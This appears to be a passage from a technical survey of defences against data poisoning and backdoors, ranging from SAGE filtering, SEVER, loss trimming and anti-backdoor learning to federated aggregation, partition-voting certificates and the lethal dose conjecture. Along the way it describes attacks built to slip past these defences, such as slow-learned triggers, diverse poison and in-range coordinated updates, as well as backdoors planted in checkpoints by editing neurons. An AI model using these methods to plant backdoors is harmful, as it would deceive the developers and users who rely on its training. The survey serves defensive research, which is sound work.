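Twenty-two images are far too few to train a detector on. SAGE instead uses a network trained on a separate collection of photographs to convert each image into 256 numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. It then estimates the probability that image i is poisoned:

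ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and verified image j, with a maximum of 1, and gⱼ is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ controls how much more weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes image i if the result is 0.5 or more.

Suppose τ is 10, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. The result is 2e⁹ / (2e⁹ + 20e⁶), or 0.67, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.8, the result would be 0.42 and SAGE would keep the image.

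Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on three attacks that use correctly labelled poison to make the model misclassify one particular image. Each attack added 500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average, while removing no more than 2% of the training set. The attack success rate fell from between 15% and 100% to 5% or less. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images but still reduced the success rate from 30% to 10%.

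Backdoors were harder to remove. The next table gives success rates for four backdoor attacks that each poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and kept the labels correct. The three Wicked attacks use different triggers, but all carefully select which images to poison.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
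| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

SAGE was the most consistent of the three, but it left backdoors that worked 27% to 46% of the time, which is still dangerous. Another defence, FLARE, reduced all four rates to about 10% or less, but by deleting so much data that the model got only about half of ordinary images right.

The choice of verified clean images mattered too. When the researchers picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, the number of clean images that SAGE wrongly removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

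Han and colleagues did not test attackers who know about SAGE. They argue that such an attacker would not know which images the defender had verified, and might not have the network that measures similarity. But an attacker could get around both problems by making the poisoned images differ from one another, so that finding two would reveal little about the rest. This might make each image less effective, but nobody has measured by how much.

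The researchers also did not test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the clean part of the verified set. A developer has to find some poison before using SAGE, so it seems most useful for cleaning up after someone has discovered an attack.

### Datasets and models from other people

Companies that build coding agents often start with a dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) that someone else has published. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes how poison in either one can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer.

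A developer who carefully cleans their own data can still inherit a backdoor from a checkpoint, and ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. The attacker may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent a hidden behaviour, but that AI agents built on leading models were able to find the edits.

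Hashes help with some of these attacks. If someone edits a popular checkpoint and uploads the altered copy, its hash will not match the original publisher's. But if the publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the hash will still match. The same is true of skills, which are add-ons that people share for AI agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how one malicious skill in a shared registry can reach every agent that installs it automatically, with effects that hash checks cannot detect.

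### What preferring known sources costs

A developer could avoid many of these problems by using only sources they know. This may be practical for a small post-training set, because the developer can name every supplier, but in pretraining it would exclude most of the web. The loss would be greater for some topics and languages than for others. Unknown sites include personal pages and small forums where people write about things that larger publishers ignore. In languages with little text online, there may be few known sources apart from state media and Wikipedia.

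Relying on fewer sources also makes each of them a better target. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. Multilingual datasets tend to depend on Wikipedia more than English ones do. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English editions they studied were easier to poison than the English one.

A developer who approves a whole site also approves text from people they know nothing about. Wikipedia accepts edits from strangers, and many news sites and blogs accept comments, which can bring poisoned text into a corpus from an otherwise respectable page. A domain can also keep its reputation after changing hands, as the expired domains did.

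Carlini and colleagues suggest relying on agreement between sites instead, for example by keeping an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites at once, or get other sites to copy the poisoned pair. The rule would also discard accurate data that only one site had published.

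## Training methods that discount suspicious examples

Some poisoned examples may remain even after a developer carefully selects and cleans the data. Robust learning methods are designed to limit their effect during training. The simplest version of the problem is estimating an average when an attacker has chosen a share ε of the numbers. This problem matters for real models because each training step is based on an average of gradients.

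An attacker who controls a single number in a list can move the average as far as they like by making that number extreme enough. The median, the middle number in the sorted list, is much harder to move. If the clean numbers follow a normal distribution and the attacker controls 3% of the list, the most damaging attack is to put all the fake numbers at one end. This shifts the median by about 0.04 standard deviations of the clean numbers, however extreme the fake ones are. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest numbers and averages the rest. If it drops 3% at each end, the same attack moves it by about 0.07 standard deviations.

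*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why no method can beat the median's worst case here, even with unlimited data. Two clean distributions with centres close together overlap so much that an attacker can make the datasets identical by adding poison to each. With 3% poison, the centres can be up to 0.078 apart. At that distance, any estimate of the centre is off by at least 0.039 for one of the two distributions.

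### Averages with many features

The median works much less well when each example has many features. Poisoned examples at an ordinary distance from the centre, which distance detectors miss, can move the average by ε√d standard deviations, where ε is the fraction of the data that is poisoned and d is the number of features. If 3% of the data is poisoned, and each poisoned example is one standard deviation too high in each of 10,000 independent features, the average moves by 0.03 × √10,000, or three standard deviations.

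Taking the median of each feature separately does slightly worse. Each median moves by only 0.039, but over 10,000 features the total shift is 0.039 × √10,000, or 3.9. Another kind of median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples, can also have an error that grows with ε√d. The Tukey median avoids this by considering every direction, but nobody knows a fast way to calculate it.

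In 2016, two research groups published the first fast methods whose error grows little or not at all with the number of features. One of them, filtering, does not need to find every poisoned example, because those scattered in random directions mostly cancel out and only those that push the same way matter. To move the average by δ in some direction, a share ε of the data must lie about δ/ε from the centre in that direction. By the same calculation as for spectral signatures, this adds roughly δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example, δ is 3 and ε is 0.03, so the variance in the poisoned direction rises from 1 to about 300.

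A basic version of filtering first discards examples that are impossibly far from the rest, then works as follows:

1. Calculate the average μ of the data and the direction v in which the data varies most.
2. If the variance along v is about what clean data would have, stop and return μ.
3. Otherwise, give each example x the score (v · (x − μ))².
4. Pick a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every example at or above it, and go back to step 1.

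In this case, clean examples score about 10 on average. If all the poison is at one point, each poisoned example scores about 9,400. Removing every example that scores above a random threshold between 0 and 9,400 will nearly always remove all the poison and few or no clean examples. The spectral signatures method uses the same score, but applies it to a network's representations and in a single round.

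More careful attackers make the scores of poisoned and clean examples overlap, so the filter has to remove some clean examples too. It still makes progress because the poisoned examples account for most of the excess variance and therefore most of the high scores. Across all rounds, the number of clean examples removed is probably no more than a small multiple of the number of poisoned ones. A gentler version lowers the weight of high-scoring examples instead of deleting them.

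If the clean data is roughly normal with known variances, the error is at most a constant times ε√ln(1/ε), which is 0.056 when 3% of the data is poisoned (ε = 0.03). If the developer knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is at most a constant times σ√ε, or 0.17σ. Neither bound depends on the number of features, d, but the amount of data needed does. For normal data, it grows with d/ε², which is about 11 million examples here.

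The guarantee also holds only if poison is a minority of the data and the clean data has few extreme values. Filters can also be slow. According to *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022), most may need a number of rounds that grows with the dimension d, although newer ones need far fewer. Diakonikolas and Kane report that randomised filters usually finished in a few rounds on real datasets.

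### SEVER

Developers rarely want an average of the data, but they can apply the same filter to gradients. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that first trains a model on all the data. It then calculates each example's gradient at the final parameters, scores the gradients along their direction of greatest variance, removes the examples with the highest scores, and trains again. The idea is that poisoned examples can change the learned parameters only if their gradients are large and point the same way.

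The researchers tested SEVER on the Enron emails with Koh and colleagues' attacks, using 96 settings. They compared it with simpler defences that removed emails with unusual features, high loss or large gradients. With 1% poison, the worst attack on SEVER caused 7.3% test error, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences and 3% without poison.

With 3% poison, the worst error rose to 13.5%. The model had classified some of the poisoned emails correctly after the first round of training, so their gradients were zero and SEVER could not detect them. They began to increase the error only after SEVER had removed other poisoned emails. A third round of removal cut the error to 7.4% or less in the six attacks that had caused this problem.

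Researchers tested SEVER on predicting the activity of drug molecules, with 10% of the data poisoned. Its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without poison. Most of the simpler defences did worse than no defence because they mainly removed good data, as TRIM did under stealthy poison. SEVER's error stayed fairly low even when the researchers tuned the attack against it. Stealthier attacks have appeared since, including those that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested against SEVER and two other defences.

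SEVER also has a theoretical guarantee. If the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, then with high probability the method finds parameters at which the average loss on clean data has a slope of at most a constant times σ√ε, however many parameters there are. This limits damage to general accuracy but does not rule out a backdoor.

These experiments used linear models with at most a few thousand parameters. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing the gradients of a million examples would take 14 petabytes, so a developer would have to compress them heavily, which could lose the poisoned direction. The developer would also have to train the model several times.

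### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

Using loss takes much less computation than using gradients, because loss is one number per example and training already calculates it. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, train a network briefly, keep the fraction α of examples with the lowest loss, retrain from scratch on those, and repeat. The method assumes that a network learns clean examples first, so bad ones still have a high loss early in training.

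Trimming works well for wrong labels. When 30% of each CIFAR-10 class had the same wrong label, ordinary training reached 73.5% accuracy and trimming reached 87.1%, close to the 90.7% achieved with only the correctly labelled images. The developer has to know roughly how much of the data is bad, although being somewhat wrong about this did little harm in the experiments.

They also tested trimming against four backdoors, each planted with about 250 watermarked images, which made up 5% of one class. Trimming reduced the attack success rate from 96–98% to 1.3% or less, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. It needed early stopping, which means ending each of the first few training rounds before the network has time to fit everything. Without this, the poisoned images also reached a low loss and trimming performed poorly.

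High loss is a poor guide to how dangerous an example is. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained small GPT-2 models on text mixed with random tokens. When 20% of the data was noise, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. The models learned the noise very slowly, so trimming the examples with the highest loss would remove the noise first, even though it barely raised the loss on clean text.

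Trimming can also fail against coordinated poison that the model fits well, such as Koh and colleagues' clusters. In one SEVER test on artificial data, removing high-loss examples left more than 30% error with just 1.5% poison. SEVER's error under the same attack was close to the 5.8% achieved without poison.

### Unlearning the examples with the lowest loss

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, make the opposite assumption about how networks learn poisoned examples. They planted nine backdoors in CIFAR-10, each in 10% of the images, and found that during training the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. Their explanation is that a network can use the trigger as an easy shortcut to the label, but takes longer to learn to recognise a real dog or lorry.

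Both findings may be right. Shen and Sanghavi's backdoors used about 0.5% of the images, so a batch of 128 contained less than one poisoned image on average, compared with about 13 at a poison share of 10%. A network that has rarely seen the trigger will classify a mislabelled bird by its appearance, so the loss on that image will be high. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned examples fell faster as the poison share rose. If this explanation is correct, a developer who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned can't tell whether to distrust the examples with the highest loss or those with the lowest.

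Anti-backdoor learning starts by exaggerating the difference in speed. For the first 20 passes through the data, it replaces each example's loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

where γ is 0.5. Training lowers ℓ as usual while it is above 0.5, but pushes it back up when it falls below. Clean examples therefore hover around 0.5, while many poisoned ones drop so quickly that they fall well past it. The method then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In one test on CIFAR-10, all of these were poisoned. Without the change to the loss, only 26% were.

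When 10% of the training data is poisoned, setting aside 1% of the data leaves most of the poison in the training set. Discarding that 1% and retraining from scratch left the backdoor working 100% of the time. Anti-backdoor learning instead continues training on all the data to restore accuracy, then uses its last 20 passes to raise the loss on the isolated examples. This teaches the network that the trigger does not predict the label, and it reduced the backdoor's success rate to 3%. Training against a few confirmed poisoned examples can therefore be more effective than deleting them.

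The method reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%. The worst case was 29.8%, for an attack that blends features of several real images. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 84.8%, slightly above that of the undefended poisoned networks but below the 89.1% of a network trained on clean data. On a dataset with no poison, the method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Some backdoors survived when the poison share reached 70%.

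Small attacks are more worrying. The defence worked well when 1% of the training data was poisoned, the smallest share the researchers tested, but they note that some backdoors need only 50 or 100 images. If a training set of 50,000 images contained 50 poisoned ones, at least 450 of the 500 examples the method sets aside would be clean, and it would try to unlearn those too.

### Attackers who control how fast poison is learned

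Li and colleagues argued that a strong backdoor has to be easy to learn, and left attacks designed to avoid a low loss for future work. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes such an attack against a newer defence, which adds a separate branch to the network to absorb whatever is learned quickly. The attacker adjusts the trigger in each poisoned image to slow down learning, hoping the main network will absorb the backdoor instead. On CIFAR-10, the attack planted a backdoor with a 99.99% success rate, so a backdoor designed to be learned slowly can still be strong.

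Many later defences still depend on differences in how a model learns clean and poisoned examples. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several successors to anti-backdoor learning, including one that repeatedly re-sorts the data into clean and poisoned pools and one that isolates examples in stages to reduce false positives. These changes may improve the sorting, but an attacker can weaken all of these defences by making poisoned examples behave like clean ones during training.

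Another option is to compare the suspect network with a model trained on other data. The defence in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) looks for images that the suspect network labels with confidence but that CLIP, a general model of images and text, matches poorly to their labels. Its adaptive tests poisoned 5% of the data, with some attacks using fainter triggers and others mixing features from different classes to disrupt CLIP's matching. Many poisoned images escaped detection, but these mostly had weak triggers, and the defence caught most of the strongly triggered ones. For the triggers tested, attackers therefore had to choose between hiding the poison and making it effective.

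### Practising on simulated poison

Adversarial training against poisons trains a network to resist the attacker's examples without trying to identify them. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), the training program simulates an attack on the network at each step. It splits a batch of images in two and treats one part as possible targets. It slightly alters the images in the other part so that training on them would push the network towards wrong answers on the targets. It then trains the network on both parts with their correct labels.

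The researchers assumed that the real attacker can alter each pixel only slightly. They tested the defence against attackers who knew about it and had trained their own copy of the network with the same method. Without the defence, the attacks succeeded between 56% and 100% of the time across seven combinations of attack and training method. Training the network against only gradient matching, one of the strongest attacks, reduced every success rate to 10% or less. Training against one attack therefore protected well against the others, though each rate for the targeted attacks comes from just 20 trials.

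In a test that retrained only the last layer of a network, the defence reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6% and increased training time from 8 minutes to 40. Activation clustering and spectral signatures stopped the same attack completely, with little or no loss of accuracy, although the researchers had given these filters the exact number of poisoned images.

The method was less effective against visible triggers, which can completely change a small patch of an image. In the next test, the attacker added a 4-by-4-pixel patch to 5% of the training images, showing either a noisy checkerboard or the Firefox logo. The table gives the attack success rate after training the network on different kinds of patch.

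| Patches used for practice | Checkerboard trigger | Logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Patches optimised to do the most harm | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Training with noise as the simulated poison helped against a noisy trigger but much less against a logo. Pieces of other images worked best overall, but the backdoor still succeeded a quarter of the time. The choice of simulated poison matters, and a defender has to make it before knowing what the attacker will do. Choosing well seems harder for web text than for images, because an attacker who can write whole documents is not limited to small changes.

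### Combining updates from data nobody can inspect

In federated learning, the server can't inspect the participants' data, but it can replace the ordinary average of their updates with something more robust. Two common choices are to take the median or the trimmed mean of each parameter separately. A third, Krum, picks a single participant's update and ignores the rest. If there are n participants and the server expects at most f hostile ones, Krum gives each update g a score,

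score(g) = the sum of ‖g − g′‖² over its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours g′

and uses the update with the lowest score. The idea is that honest updates cluster together.

For example, five honest participants send the values 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 for a model with one parameter. Their average is 1.02. Two hostile participants want to lower the result. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values, and Krum compares each update with its three nearest neighbours.

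| Rule | Both hostile updates are −10 | Both hostile updates are 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −2.13 | 0.93 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Krum | 0.90 | 0.70 |

All three robust rules withstand the crude attack in the first column. In the second column, the hostile updates stay within the range of honest values, and the ordinary average comes closest to 1.02. Krum does worst because the two hostile updates match each other and one of the honest ones, so they look like the centre of the cluster.

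In the best-known attack on robust aggregation, hostile participants coordinate to send updates that are biased in the same direction but no more unusual than honest ones. In a model with a million parameters, a hostile update can shift every parameter by a tenth of a standard deviation and still lie only 100 standard deviations from the average, compared with about 1,000 for a typical honest update. The attackers can repeat this shift in every round of training.

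Research on this problem usually assumes that hostile participants can send any gradient they like. Critics have called that unrealistic where most machines run trustworthy software, since an attacker may control only the data. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) showed that limiting attackers to data offers less protection than it seems to. They proved that in personalised federated learning, where each participant gets their own version of the model, any attack with hostile gradients has an equivalent attack with poisoned data. The result requires that the system can learn a participant's preferences accurately given enough data from them.

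*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that one half of the equivalence between data poisoning and gradient attacks is easy to show, because an attacker who can send any gradient can send the one that poisoned data would have produced. The harder half is to show that poisoned data can achieve what a gradient attack can. This is done by starting with the model the attacker wants and constructing a dataset that would lead an honest program to it. Attacks built this way worked in experiments on federated linear regression and classification.

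A company therefore can't rely on secure devices to stop these attacks if users can still choose what data goes into the devices. The equivalence also means that known impossibility results apply to both kinds of attack. When participants' data differs widely, no robust rule can reliably separate a hostile participant from an honest one with unusual data, whether the attacker sends gradients or examples.

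### A limit on every method

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a similar limit for classifiers in 1988. If an attacker controls a share ε of the training examples, no learning method can guarantee an error below

ε / (1 − ε)

except for trivial tasks. For 3% poison, this is 3.1%.

Suppose, for example, that one kind of message makes up 3.1% of the real email a spam filter handles, and that it is always spam. An attacker who controls 3% of the training set adds the same number of identical messages labelled "legitimate". Half of the copies now have each label, and the dataset would be exactly the same if the message were really legitimate and the attacker had added the spam labels. The filter has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it will misclassify 3.1% of real email. Collecting more email does not help if the attacker's share stays the same.

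An attacker can choose where an error of 3.1% falls. With k poisoned examples, they can equal or outnumber the genuine examples on any topic that has k or fewer. If a corpus has only 250 genuine documents on a topic, 250 poisoned documents are enough, even if they are 0.001% of the data. A backdoor trigger may appear in no genuine examples. Knowing a document's source, or having a trusted set, may still help a developer tell which label is right.

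### Rare but true examples

Robust methods also discard good data. If no group of k poisoned examples can change what a model learns about a topic, then k genuine examples can't change it either. A model trained this way will be slow to learn anything that only a few honest people have written about.

Trimming by loss is the clearest example of how these methods can discard rare but genuine data. A rare example often has a high loss simply because the model has seen few others like it. In the backdoor tests, Shen and Sanghavi discarded 2% of the training set, or about 1,000 images. At most about 250 of these were poisoned, so at least about 750 were genuine. Average accuracy barely changed, but it would not reveal lower accuracy on a small group of unusual images.

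Developers sometimes do the reverse and favour high-loss text to train language models more efficiently. *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) describes a method that keeps the tokens with the highest loss or uncertainty and skips the predictable ones, because models learn more from rare and ambiguous text. GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters needed less computation to reach a given loss when trained this way. A defence that trims high-loss text would discard much of what this method keeps. Selecting for high loss could also give extra weight to any poison that the model has not yet learned.

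Removing unusual examples can sometimes improve a model. In the drug experiment, when the poison share was small, every defence lowered the error below that of a model trained on the original, unpoisoned dataset, apparently because the data already contained a few natural outliers. Those may have been measurement errors, which should be removed, but the filter might not distinguish such errors from correct measurements of unusual molecules.

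## Splitting the data and taking a vote

Filtering by gradient or loss works only if poison affects those quantities in the way the defender expects. Voting avoids this assumption by limiting how many models each example can reach. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described the basic method:

1. Assign every training example to one of S separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
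2. Train one model on each part.
3. Show each new input to all S models and output the class that gets the most votes.

For images, their rule adds up the pixel values, divides the total by S and uses the remainder as the part number. If the images were instead assigned to parts in turn, inserting one at the front would move every later image into a different part and change every model. The same part must also always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the images in each part and fixed the random numbers used in training.

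### Why the result of the vote holds

Suppose the winning class has a votes and its closest rival has b. An attacker adds one example to the training set, and it lands in one of the parts. The other S − 1 parts contain exactly the same data as before, so their models vote exactly as before. At worst, the affected model switches from the winner to the rival, which cuts the lead by two. After k such changes the lead is at least

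(a − b) − 2k

This is positive whenever a − b is at least 2k + 1. The argument is the same if the attacker removes examples instead.

For example, suppose 700 of 1,000 models vote for one class, 200 vote for another, and the remaining 100 are split among the rest. With 249 changes, an attacker can cut the lead from 500 votes to no less than 2, at 451 to 449, but a 250th change could produce a tie. The answer is therefore certified against 249 changes. Editing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the edited version may belong in a different part, so the certificate covers only 124 edited examples.

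A developer doesn't need clean data to use this method, or to know which examples were planted. If the training set contains up to 249 planted examples and the vote is 700 to 200, removing them all would take at most 249 changes, so models trained on the remaining data would give the same answer. The answer may still be wrong for other reasons.

The certificate also covers backdoors, because the models vote on the actual input, including any trigger. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that this assumes the trigger alone would not fool models trained on clean data.

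### Accuracy and running costs

No certificate can exceed S/2, so strong protection requires many models, each trained on only 1/S of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images were still classified correctly with a certificate.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
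|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Digits are easy enough to classify that voting could correct the mistakes of models trained on about 20 images each. On the harder datasets, splitting the data into more parts lowered both the accuracy and the typical certificate, because weaker models disagree more and the winning label's lead shrinks. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was right for fewer than half of the images, so the last column has no figure.

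The method did much better when Levine and Feizi assumed that the attacker could change only labels. All the models could then share features learned from all the unlabelled images. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate and typically withstood 392 changed labels.

Wang and Feizi ran a larger test, with 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model was 52.5% accurate, a vote among three models 35.9%, and a vote among 16 models 18.3%. The 16 models averaged 10.9% individually, so voting recovered only a little of the accuracy lost by training each model on less data. They suggest limiting the number of parts to the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples one model needs.

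Training an ensemble doesn't have to take longer than training one model. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for smaller parts of the data, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single full-sized network. Using the ensemble is slower because every model has to process every input. The 16 models took 78 seconds to classify 50,000 test images, while the single model took 14 seconds.

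### Protection beyond the certificate

The certificate is calculated as if one poisoned example could make a model vote however the attacker likes, which is rarely true. A vote among 16 models can be certified against at most eight changes, but in Wang and Feizi's tests it stopped some far larger attacks. When 1,281 training images contained a single-pixel trigger, the attack success rate was 67.4% for one model and 0.35% for the vote. A large, obvious patch was harder to stop. The vote cut the success rate from 70.3% to 22.5% with 32 poisoned images, but only from 98.3% to 97.3% with 384.

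These results fit the evidence that a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned examples. Split among 16 parts, 1,281 images come to about 80 per part, apparently too few for such a faint trigger. The 384 images with the large patch come to 24 per part, not far below the 32 that usually worked on one model. If it takes about 250 poisoned documents to backdoor one language model, an attacker who can't control which part a document goes to would need about 4,000 to backdoor all 16.

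### Making better use of the votes

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets larger certificates by letting the parts overlap. The method cuts the data into S × d small pieces and gives each piece to d of S × d models. Each model still trains on 1/S of the data, and each example still reaches 1/S of the models. But an attacker can no longer target models that vote for the winning class one at a time, because each poisoned example reaches a fixed group of d models. Some of these may already vote for the rival class, so the attacker gains nothing from them. At some attack sizes, this raised the share of test images with a correct, certified answer by 3 to 5 percentage points, but it requires training and running d times as many models.

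*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the votes for losing classes. It holds a second round between the two leading classes, in which each model votes for whichever it scored higher. In the example with 1,000 models, if 80 of the 100 models that backed other classes prefer the winner, the second-round result is 780 to 220, a lead of 560 instead of 500. The proof is more complicated because the attacker can now win the second round, knock the winner out in the first, or replace the runner-up with a class that would do better against the winner, and the certificate has to assume the attacker takes the easiest option. Run-off voting raised Finite Aggregation's certified accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. In some cases, even a run-off among the basic method's models beat ordinary Finite Aggregation with about 32 times less training.

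Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that one change is enough to control a model. For each model and each class, they calculate the smallest number of changed labels that would make the model vote for that class. They then find the set of switched votes that would change the overall result with the fewest changed labels in total.

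Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, so switching three of them would force a tie. The ordinary certificate covers two changes. If switching any one model would take 20 changed labels, forcing a tie would take 60, so the exact certificate covers 59.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten models typically withstood 219 changed labels under this method, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data did better than any ensemble. When the task was to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, the single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's was zero. Splitting the data makes robustness easy to prove, but it may leave each model less robust than one trained on all the data.

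This work covers only changed labels, and the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler model that mathematicians can analyse. The advantage of few parts also depended on strong regularisation, a penalty that stops the model from fitting individual examples too closely. With weak regularisation, more parts still helped.

### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that would apply to every defence. If the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean examples to get some input right, then no method can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples, up to a constant factor, in a training set of N. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows what clean data looks like and can add and remove examples.

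As in Kearns and Li's argument, the attacker makes data from one possible world look like data from another in which the right answer differs. If the two worlds differ in only a fraction δ of examples, this takes about δN changes. A learner has to see roughly 1/δ examples to find one that distinguishes the two worlds, so n is at least on the order of 1/δ. If n is about 1/δ, the attacker needs about N/n changes.

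The general claim remains a conjecture, but Wang and colleagues proved it for three simplified tasks. In the easiest, the examples already fall into perfectly separate groups, and the learner only has to learn each group's label. In the second, the learner has to classify points from normally distributed groups that have the same spread in every direction. In the hardest, the learner has to memorise unrelated facts.

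If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. With a million training examples and a task that needs 1,000, the limit is around 1,000 poisoned examples. Splitting the data into 1,000 parts gives each model the 1,000 examples it needs, and a vote of 700 to 200 is certified against 249 changes, which is within a constant factor of the limit. Getting larger certificates would then require models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on road signs without losing accuracy, mainly by training on a wider variety of altered copies of the images.

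For rare facts, the conjecture gives the same limit as before, that poisoning can succeed once there are roughly as many poisoned examples as genuine ones. If a dataset of N examples covers m unrelated facts equally often, a learner needs about m examples to see a particular fact. The limit is then about N/m poisoned examples, which is also the number of genuine examples of that fact. Skills that draw on many related examples should be much safer.

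*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the limit could overstate the power of attackers who can only add examples and who want to lower overall accuracy. The best such attacks on CIFAR-10 needed 3% poison to reduce an undefended model's accuracy from 95% to 81%.

### Targeted attacks and randomness

In another line of theory, the attacker sees both the training data and the test input before choosing the poison. The learner's error rate then depends on the poison share ε and on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the available models can label in every possible way. More flexible models have a larger d.

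Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues showed in 2022 that if one of the available models is always right, the best achievable error is about dε. Real data is usually too noisy for any model to be always right. For that case, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) that the attacker can add about √(dε) to the error of the best model. With d = 10 and 0.01% poison, the two formulas give 0.1% and 3.2%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

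To do this well on noisy data, the learner has to make some choices at random. Suppose the training data is 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and the task is to predict one more toss. Without poison, every method is wrong half the time. One fixed rule is to predict whichever side came up more often. The number of heads will be within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can alter just over 1% of the data can raise this rule's error from 50% to over 95% by making the wrong side the majority.

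Now suppose the rule predicts heads with a probability that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as the share of heads among the tosses goes from 45% to 55%. Altering 1% of the tosses moves this probability by only ten percentage points, and the error rises to about 60%.

Chornomaz and colleagues also proved that randomness can give the same protection even when the attacker sees the random numbers before choosing the poison. A learner whose random numbers are known still differs from a fixed rule, because the attacker has to choose the task before seeing them.

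For large neural networks, d is so big that √(dε) exceeds 1 at any realistic poison share, so the formula gives no useful guarantee. The coin example still explains why voting cannot certify some inputs. When two classes are nearly tied, a few changes can decide the result.

### Voting on generated text

A language model produces text one token at a time, so an ensemble can vote on each token. All the models receive the prompt and the tokens chosen so far, and the winning token becomes the next one in the text.

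In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out that certifying each token separately doesn't work. Suppose 20 models vote 18 to 2 for the fifth token, which gives a certificate against seven changes. That vote depends on the four tokens before it. If two poisoned examples are enough to change the first token, the vote for the fifth will be based on different text, and the earlier count no longer applies. A passage is therefore secure only against the number of changes that all of its tokens can withstand.

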